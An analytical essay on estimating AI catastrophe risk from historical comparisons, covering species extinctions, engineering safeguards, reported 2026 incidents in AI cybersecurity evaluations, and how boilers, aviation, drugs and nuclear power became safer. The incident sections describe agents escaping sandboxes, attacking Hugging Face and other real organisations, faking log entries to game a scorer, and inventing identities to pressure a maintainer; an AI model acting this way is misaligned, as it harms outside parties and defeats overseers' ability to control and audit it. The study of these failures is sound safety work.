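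The comparison with new species is also weak on competition for habitat, because AI's needs overlap with ours mainly in land, energy and materials. Freitas-Groff sets this aside because hunting and land clearing both involved a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbors, which an AI could also do. But this assumes that the AI doesn't care about its neighbors, which is what the two sides disagree about. How strongly AI would compete with us also depends on its scale. A few data centers take little from anyone, but an AI that kept expanding could eventually need land that people use to grow food.

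Humans also differ from the animals that died out. Most megafauna lived in fairly small numbers and bred slowly, so even light hunting could wipe them out. Rats and pigeons, by contrast, have done well alongside people. Humans breed slowly too, but there are over 8 billion of us, spread across every continent, which makes us much harder to exterminate than mammoths.

The largest difference is that AI developers choose which systems to build, test them and decide when to release them. Species that lost out to a new one, as mammoths did to humans, had no such control. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason his species figures might be too high. He still leans slightly toward thinking them too low, because he expects absolute as well as relative intelligence to matter, especially if AI can improve itself. Designing AI also protects people only if developers know how to give it the goals they want,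 and Ngo doubts that they do.

These objections weaken the species comparison as a source of probabilities. The comparison still shows that a more capable newcomer can destroy others without hating them or even noticing them. But there is only one really close case, our own species, and an extinction rate calculated from it is weak evidence about a newcomer that people built and can still change.

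### Testing the technology comparison

"Technology" covers toothbrushes, vaccines and nerve gas, so knowing that something belongs to the category gives us very little information about whether it is dangerous. People who praise technology's record also tend to leave out weapons. A larger sample helps only if its members are similar in the ways that affect how dangerous they are, and thousands of harmless toothbrushes are no evidence about nerve gas. So it is not enough to argue that a broad class at least contains many cases, while nobody has yet been able to study a superhuman AI.

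General-purpose technologies are a more natural class to compare AI with, but ITIF lists only half a dozen, far too few to measure a rare risk. By the survival formula, six technologies without an extinction would put the risk from the next one at about 7%, slightly above the arithmetic mean for newly intelligent species. That estimate is high mainly because the list is so short.

The ITIF essay's argument from gradual development is also weak. Its history of AI may be right, but long, steady development does not limit what the end product can do. Humans evolved gradually from other apes, and for a long time they would have looked like a threat only to their prey. Physicists studied radioactivity for four decades before they discovered fission.

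Narayanan and Kapoor have a different problem, which is that they use "normal" as both a prediction and a recommendation. If AI counts as normal partly because people should control it, then calling it normal is no evidence that they will succeed. The prediction needs separate support, and they offer some. According to their guide, the case for slow economic change and the case for safety rest on largely different arguments, so a reader could accept one without the other. The economic case draws on past technologies such as electricity. The safety case is mainly that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't look very hard. The history of electricity can't confirm this, because electricity never had aims of its own that people had to keep in check. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems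 become able to improve themselves.

Even so, the technology comparison is better suited to estimating net effect. Past technologies removed dangers as well as adding them, so their record can in principle inform estimates of both. Freitas-Groff's figures for species leave out any help a new species might give. For example, humans may one day deflect an asteroid, which would protect gorillas too.

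### Can anyone justify a choice of class?

Philosophers call this choice of comparison the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct, but they give opposite predictions for an Englishman with tuberculosis, who belongs to both groups. The natural solution is to look at other Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. For AI, that would mean looking at earlier technologies that were more intelligent than their inventors, but there are none.

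Without such cases, people tend to choose a class that fits what they already believe. Lowenstein became frightened of AI after reading Bostrom, and says he then looked for something to write that would persuade people to take the threat seriously. The ITIF essay argues against stringent regulation and picks technologies whose benefits few people would give up. This doesn't make either argument wrong, but the choice of example is weak evidence. The dispute over whether AI will transform society at all has the same problem, as Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable*. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025.

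Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons face a version of this problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that the comparison often rests on the scale of the possible harm. That may be a sensible basis for finding policy ideas, but it is circular for estimating risk, because the comparison is chosen by assuming that AI is very dangerous. The review also reports the criticism that nuclear history is a single case.

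Freitas-Groff addresses the criticism that forecasters are playing "reference-class tennis", answering each comparison with a rival one. He replies that some reference classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. On his figures, anyone who wants an estimate far above 10% has to rely mainly on what humans did to other animals, though the figures don't show whether that reliance is justified.

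A better way to choose a comparison is to ask what caused the outcome in past cases and whether AI shares that cause. Freitas-Groff's data on invasive mammals give a small example. Each predator species that people introduced to an island raised a native bird's chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while his figure for each introduced plant-eater is zero. Both kinds of animal were new to the islands, and their effects differed because the predators lived by killing. This suggests that what a newcomer is trying to do matters more than whether it is new and capable.

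Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers colonialism's effect on indigenous societies the closest precedent for his worst scenario. The colonizers were the same species as the people they colonized, but they had better weapons and ships, carried diseases, and wanted the land. So a large gap in power combined with conflicting aims can be enough for disaster, and the argument about species may put too much emphasis on intelligence. Comparing AI with earlier technologies is not necessarily reassuring either, because humans controlled the colonizers' technology the whole time.

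The table applies this approach to four features.

| Feature | Past cases where it seems to have mattered | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aims that conflict with those of the people or animals at risk | Introduced predators, colonial conquest | Disputed |
| A need for the resources they live on | Farming and wildlife, engines and horses | Depends on how much land and energy AI comes to use |
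| A large advantage in power | Humans and megafauna, colonial conquest | Not over humanity as a whole so far, disputed for the future |
| People at risk can test it, change it and stop it | Electricity, vaccines | Mostly so far, disputed for more capable systems |

The first three features make disaster more likely and the last makes it less likely. A forecaster should choose the features before looking at the probabilities they produce, or he or she will again choose the ones that give the desired answer. Even then, there are so few past cases that two careful people could disagree about which features were the real causes.

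This approach also changes what it means to mix the two classes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining their view with its main rival can produce an inconsistent jumble, and that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong altogether. But a forecaster can think that one of the views is right without knowing which. Let q be the chance that AI becomes an agent with conflicting aims that people cannot stop. Let s be the risk of catastrophe if that happens and t the risk if AI remains a tool. The total risk that AI adds is then

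P = q × s + (1 − q) × t

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 50%, like the share of megafauna species that died out, and t is 0.1%. If q is 1%, the risk is about 0.6%. If q is 20%, the risk is about 10%. Two people who accept the same history can therefore reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of more than fifteen because they disagree about q. Counting inventions or extinct animals can't settle that disagreement, because q depends on how AI systems behave when people give them goals and the means to pursue them.

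## Does AI's ability to act on its own break the comparison?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools without a person approving each one. Unlike a steam boiler, it may look for a way around anything that blocks it. This matters because the good safety record of many earlier technologies is partly due to engineering methods that assume machines fail by accident.

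### Random failure and goal-directed failure

Suppose a boiler has a relief valve and an automatic shutoff, and each fails once in every 100 times the pressure gets too high. If the failures are independent, both safeguards will fail once in every 10,000 times (1/100 × 1/100). A third independent safeguard of the same quality would make that one in a million, so engineers can build a very safe machine from fairly unreliable parts.

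The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The result depends heavily on the last term.

| Chance that the second safeguard fails once the first has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Ordinary machines can lose this protection too. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic failures are normal in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another. In *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, Nageswaran applies this argument to AI agents. He cites an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents with email accounts and long-term memory, and documented 11 successful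 attacks. In several cases, he writes, no single design decision caused the failure.

An agent makes the problem worse because it can search for a way past both safeguards. If it tries many routes to its goal, it may find one that avoids them both, and it will then use that route. High pressure involves no such search for a way around the valve and the shutoff.

An AI agent may also get past safeguards one at a time. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating a given safeguard. If the agent has to defeat two safeguards in the same attempt, it needs 10,000 attempts on average. If the first safeguard stays defeated while the agent works on the second, it needs only about 200, because the average numbers of attempts add instead of multiplying.

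Another problem is that copies of an AI model can all fail together. Suppose a country has 1,000 boilers, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding in a given year. On average one explodes every ten years, and there is practically no chance that they all explode at once. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an AI model share a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making every copy fail at once. The average number of failures per year is the same, but a society that can handle one failure every ten years may not be able to handle a thousand on the same day.

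A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety for the AI copies than for the boilers. The boilers would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going a century without an explosion, so a clean century would be very strong evidence that they were safer than assumed. The AI copies would have a 99% chance of a clean century. Counting each copy as a separate test would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

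### Earlier agents

Agency is much older than AI. Working animals, armies, corporations and pathogens all act without step-by-step direction, and people have found ways to manage each.

In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, compares independent AI agents to domesticated animals. He adds that the analogy has limits, because people usually imagine harm from an animal as a single violent act, whereas many AI agents might each pose little risk but do serious harm together. Farmers bred docile animals, fenced them in and often had to pay for the damage the animals did. Making owners pay would carry over to AI fairly easily. Fences carry over less well, because animals don't get much better at escaping from one generation to the next, while new AI models are often much more capable than the last ones.

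Governments control armies through a chain of command, military courts, and pay and supplies, but this sometimes fails. In 193 the Roman emperor's bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard, murdered him and auctioned off the throne. Control over supplies carries over to AI, since agents need computers and electricity. The threat of punishment probably doesn't, because an AI system has no family or freedom to lose.

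Corporations are a closer precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor use them in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Companies that ran American steamboats, mines and early aircraft neglected safety because much of the harm fell on other people. According to the essay, regulation ends such races to the bottom by making companies pay for poor safety, and AI companies are no exception. But corporations have escaped control for long periods. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India before the British government took over in 1858. The comparison is also limited because corporations consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders or warn the authorities.

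Pathogens have no goals, but they can still evolve resistance to defenses. When doctors in the 1940s treated tuberculosis with streptomycin alone, the bacteria often became resistant within months. Giving a second drug at the same time worked much better, because few bacteria could resist both. The combination protected patients only if the bacteria had to resist both drugs at once. AI agents should likewise face multiple safeguards that they would have to defeat at once, although, unlike bacteria, they may be able to read about those safeguards.

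Including armies and pathogens as precedents makes the history look worse, because they account for more than half of the large catastrophes Steinhardt counted. In most wars the armies were following orders, so those wars weren't failures of control. Still, someone who groups AI with these earlier agents can't also cite the good record of boilers and power lines as evidence about AI.

### The 2026 incidents

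In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through a shared weak point, an internal service that supplied them with software.

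OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After one agent shared a way in, hundreds of others began using it within hours. Because the agents influenced one another, the whole event was far more likely than it would have been if each had acted independently.

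The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had quickly found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but some had read a published paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject such answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. In the text they generated while working, agents noted that the attack was outside their task. Most joined anyway, though a few declined.

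OpenAI says that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and found no sign that its public models or software had changed. The cleanup apparently involved roughly a third of the company's infrastructure, according to an opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*.

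Much of this was avoidable. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't understand what those signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that, according to OpenAI's later tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on this test. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the breach, though, because OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, and they got through it using flaws that nobody had known about.

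The investigators' figures are approximate. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze over a thousand very long transcripts. They could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. In the most serious case, the model Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model, Mythos 5, published software containing hidden malicious code, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application.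 The two organizations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the break-ins.

Misconfiguration explains more here than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. The models still differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after writing that the system was real. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, while the research model stopped. Anthropic sees a possible trend toward better behavior in newer models, though it warns that three cases are not a controlled comparison.

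The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

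Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, contained an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less informative than they look, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions stemmed from that agent's efforts.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

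All these incidents happened in tests where agents were told to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. They show what agents can do under those conditions, but not how often agents would do the same in ordinary use.

### Whether older methods of control are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for AI to escape control, a capable system must first gain a lot of power and then use it against people. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly try to prevent the harmful use of power by giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep AI systems from gaining that power by limiting what they can do.

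They also argue that there are many options between trusting an AI and having a person approve everything it does, most of them from older engineering. Auditors can check a system before its release, and monitors can watch it afterward. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, is to give each user or program only the access it needs. Developers can also make actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

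Some of these methods work much better than others against a system that searches for ways around them. Adding a second safeguard of the same kind depends on the two failing independently, whereas least privilege doesn't, because an agent with no route to the internet can't attack another company however many strategies it tries. Security engineers have also spent decades defending computers against intelligent attackers, so they never assumed that failures would be random. Engineering history is therefore more useful here than the boiler example suggests.

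But least privilege works only if developers know what access an agent has. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that was supposed to give them only software, and Anthropic thought its agents had no internet connection. Auditing also has a weakness, because an agent, unlike a boiler, can learn to fake the readings used to check it. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained false entries that agents had produced by tampering with the system that ran their commands. All were small tests, and the agents seem to have had the automatic scorer in mind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, an auditor can't fully trust a log that the system under audit can change.

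Critics of the AI companies think the incidents show plain neglect. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology), they argue that known methods would have stopped the attack and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they concede that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem" and will need new research, better tools and changes in how companies work. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

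On the evidence so far, they are probably right that people could have prevented these incidents. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the setup it already used for ChatGPT, and agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That protection is incomplete, though, because a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and one agent's discovery had been enough to bring in hundreds of others.

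The incidents count more heavily against another of their claims, that market forces will be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth selling. OpenAI and Anthropic had money, expert staff and strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into other companies, but both failed to take known precautions. So did AISI, which doesn't sell products. Market forces may work better for products than for internal tests, since customers can see when a product fails. But a forecast of catastrophic risk has to include neglect, because people will run future systems too, and a disaster caused by neglect can do as much harm as one that nobody knew how to prevent.

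A clearer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be an incident in which agents got through even though the developer had all the known controls running. The July attack partly fits that description because it involved previously unknown flaws, but the monitoring was off.

### Unauthorized action and lasting aims

An agent can break its rules without having any lasting aim against people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls unsanctioned actions like those in AISI's test "genie behavior". The system pursues the goal it was given, but in ways nobody wanted. The fear behind the comparison with new species is instead that AI systems will have goals of their own, keep them from one task to the next, and resist people who get in the way.

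The 2026 incidents are good evidence of genie behavior but much weaker evidence of lasting aims. Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had pursued a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete the task it set them. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes some comfort that OpenAI's system was only trying to cheat on a test, though he expects more such incidents. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

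One detail in OpenAI's account fits the pessimistic view better. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group, which resembles the resource-seeking that pessimists expect from AI. But the agents did this to beat the scorer, and the group's activity fell sharply when many of the runs ended.

Commentators disagree sharply about the attack's significance. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but notes that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

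These incidents should only slightly raise the estimated chance that future AI systems will develop lasting aims, because the incidents were fairly likely either way. Suppose someone puts that chance at 10%, and thinks that incidents like these were 90% likely if AI systems will develop such aims and 60% likely if they won't. That estimate should rise to about 14%. The incidents should have a bigger effect on estimates of the risk from AI that stays a tool, since they show that a system can do serious harm while working on an assignment.

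How much harm an AI agent could do on its own depends partly on whether people can stop it. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the first alert. OpenAI took much longer to notice, but once it did, it could shut the agents down because they were running on its own computers. Joseph says shutting off a rogue agent requires tracing the harm to it, finding the hardware it runs on and the person responsible, and having some way to force a shutdown. He doubts all of this will be possible if agents run in other countries or on many scattered machines. An agent that nobody could switch off might keep doing damage for a long time just to finish its task, even if it had no hostility toward people.

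## How did earlier technologies become safer?

Better precautions would have prevented most of the AI incidents of 2026 and many accidents in older industries. Those industries became safer after people found out what had gone wrong and somebody made companies change, which sometimes took decades.

### Steam boilers

In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A bill on dangerous boilers reached Congress soon afterward but failed. Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that each law applied only to travel within the state that passed it.

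Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections but did not specify what to check, and inspectors depended on a $5 fee from the boat's owner for their income. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found that the law had no measurable effect on safety. Under a second, much stricter law in 1852, the government paid the inspectors, who had to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order changes and license engineers.

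The figures below are based on Langlois and colleagues' yearly estimates for the Mississippi and other western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member traveling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles per explosion | Person-miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 26 million | 5 million |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 123 million | 9 million |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 430 million | 54 million |

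Boilers were becoming safer long before the 1852 law, partly because mechanics kept making small improvements. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did, so the water could fall dangerously low. A separate pump that kept working at the dock came into wide use shortly before 1852, which makes it harder to tell how much the law achieved. Langlois and colleagues project that without the law the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate by 1860, so by their estimate the law mainly made boilers safer sooner.

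Ignorance of why boilers exploded also slowed progress. Many people believed that water in a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, federally funded researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this with experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849, a government report with long extracts from it came out in 10,000 copies.

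Although the risk of death per mile fell by about 90% between the first and last periods in the table, total deaths rose because people traveled nearly 28 times as many miles. The worst accident came later, in 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,500 people, more than all the boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1848 to 1857 combined.

The steamboat laws did not protect factories from boiler explosions. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from 1881, cites an insurer's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 explosions. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted rules for boilers, and in 1915 ASME published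 a national code. According to ASME, 49 states eventually wrote parts of it into law. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* lists 14 deaths by cause for 2000, when the country had more than five times as many people as in 1880.

### Commercial aviation

Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings of commercial flights worldwide. The rate fell to one in 750,000 over the next decade, one in 2.7 million by 1998–2007 and one in 13.7 million by 2018–2022. The risk has halved about every ten years, according to MIT News' *Study*, which reports these findings by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of safety agencies, but the research did not test explanations for the trend.

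Investigators have often traced plane crashes to faults that engineers could fix. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened it. Manufacturers then changed how they designed and tested cabins. LSE's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* describes how airlines also study mistakes that hurt nobody.

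Some remedies took much longer. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The United States reorganized air traffic control within a few years, but it took until the end of 1993 to require large airliners to carry a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Engineers needed much of that time to make such a system reliable.

Safety has also spread unevenly. The study divides countries into three groups by their safety records, and from 2018 to 2022 the worst group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best. Passengers in both groups fly in much the same kinds of aircraft, so the difference probably comes mostly from training, maintenance and enforcement.

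### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a useful drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical similar to antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's taste and color but not whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require a safety test. More than 100 people died. Congress had stalled on bills to reform drug law, but in 1938 it passed one that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

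That law helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that a German company introduced in 1956 and that many women took for morning sickness. When another company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to science. She kept asking for more data despite the company's heavy pressure. Late in 1961, two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, independently linked the drug to babies born with missing or very short limbs.

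Thalidomide was sold in more than 40 countries. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian, gives 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide and about 17 in the United States. This contrast is the best available measure of what the rule achieved, because drug safety has no simple statistic like aviation's deaths per boarding.

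The protection under the 1938 law was fragile, because a drug application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the 1962 law ended approval by default, required companies to report serious side effects, and demanded controlled studies showing that a drug worked. The requirement to show that a drug worked is the most famous part of the law, but it would not have stopped thalidomide, which seems to have worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his campaign over high drug prices and misleading advertisements, and the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes to pass the law.

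### Nuclear power

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania while instruments indicated that it had closed. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and more than half the reactor's core melted. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose about one-sixth that of a chest X-ray. A valve of the same type had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water, but nobody passed on a clear warning.

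After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required better training and instruments and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Within nine months the industry had set up an institute to police itself, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, and plants began to share reports of their problems. NucNet says the accident also hastened the start of international safety reviews in 1982.

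These changes had not reached the Soviet Union by 1986, when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test. The accident killed about 30 workers within months and exposed many more people to radiation. Operators shut the reactor down by inserting control rods, but the rods could briefly increase its power as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983 but had not fixed it. After the explosion they changed the rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of that type. In 1989, plant operators from around the world formed an association to inspect one another's plants.

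Nuclear power probably became safer, but the evidence is thin. The world's power reactors had two major accidents, including Chernobyl, in their first 4,000 or so reactor-years. In the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since, they have had one, at Fukushima, though it destroyed three reactors. The observed accident rate therefore fell about eightfold, but even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance that at least two of the three accidents would fall in the first fifth of the record.

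### What made the learning possible

The table shows how long each danger was known before an effective rule existed. The starting dates involve some judgment, and an earlier date would often be defensible.

| Danger | Clear warning | Effective rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1824 | 1852 | 28 years |
| Factory boilers | 1880 | 1915 | 35 years |
| Airliners colliding in flight | 1956 | 1993 | 37 years |
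| Untested drugs | 1937 | 1938 | 1 year |
| Birth defects from thalidomide | 1961 | 1962 | Under 1 year |
| Stuck valves like Three Mile Island's | 1977 | 1980 | 3 years |
| Control rods like Chernobyl's | 1983 | After 1986 | Over 3 years |

Societies could survive even the longest of these delays because every accident harmed only a small part of the society. The Brockton explosion leveled a factory, but the rest of Massachusetts survived and could write rules. This kind of learning would have been impossible after an accident that also killed the engineers and legislators.

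Accidents also had to be frequent enough to show whether a remedy had worked. As with humanity's years of survival, a short period without accidents is weak evidence. If the risk hasn't changed, there is only about a 5% chance of going three times the average gap between accidents without one, so a safe period that long is good evidence that the remedy worked. Steamboat boilers on the western rivers exploded about 14 times a year around 1850, so inspectors would have needed only about 11 weeks without an explosion, compared with 300 years for an accident that happens once a century.

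Someone also had to find the cause of the harm. Thalidomide's role was easier to identify because the limb defects it caused were so rare that doctors noticed clusters of them. If it had slightly increased the number of ordinary miscarriages instead, doctors might have taken far longer to suspect it. Even so, it took them about five years after the drug went on sale to identify it as the cause.

Finally, someone needed the power to impose a remedy. Kelsey could refuse an application, which let her keep thalidomide off the American market before anyone knew exactly what was wrong with it. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had much less power and good reason to please the owners. The drug laws came quickly partly because Congress was already considering bills and a federal agency already existed to enforce them.

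### Perrow and Wildavsky

People have long disagreed about how far this kind of learning can go. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) argues that some complex systems prone to catastrophe will keep failing however hard people try, because their parts can affect each other in unexpected ways and there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading (Perrow calls this lack of time and slack tight coupling). A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can usually replace an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small faults can combine before anybody understands what is happening. Adding safeguards may make this worse, because they also add complexity. Perrow wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems of this kind that could cause a catastrophe.

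The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took nearly the opposite view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He agreed that nobody can foresee every failure, but he concluded that people should try things on a small scale, find the errors and correct them. A rule that forbids any innovation until someone proves it harmless also blocks innovations that would have saved lives. Wildavsky thought societies should spend less on preventing speculative dangers and more on the wealth and knowledge that help them recover from any danger. He accepted that prevention makes sense for dangers that people understand well and can predict.

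Aviation's safety record counts against Perrow's pessimism. He listed aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but a passenger's risk of death per boarding has fallen about 18-fold since the decade his book appeared. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of his theory, Perrow accepts that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser. The jet engine, for instance, is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. He thinks nuclear plants might eventually become highly reliable too. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same kinds of accidents but is more confident than Perrow that people can manage the risk.

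Perrow also concedes that his theory does not cover Chernobyl or the 1984 gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. In both cases, designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. This makes his theory less useful for predicting the worst disasters. He argues that even avoidable accidents continue, because companies are under pressure to produce, investigators find it convenient to blame operators, and the public bears much of the cost.

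The chemical industry's record also makes it look safer than it was. Hundreds of plants could have caused a disaster like Bhopal, but only one did. The U.S. government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the same potential, but none became a catastrophe, because other conditions, such as the right wind or a crowded neighborhood, were missing. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's theory explained them better than its more optimistic rival did.

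Wildavsky's view fits the steamboats reasonably well, since trial and error was making them safer before Congress passed an effective law, but thalidomide counts against it. More than 40 countries tried the drug and thousands of children were harmed, while the United States waited and was largely spared. Wildavsky could fairly reply that waiting also harms people. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans, though others attributed part of the fall to other causes. The American success also depended on other countries trying the drug first, because Kelsey's doubts might have faded if none of them had sold it. No country can wait and learn from others in this way when a danger threatens the whole world.

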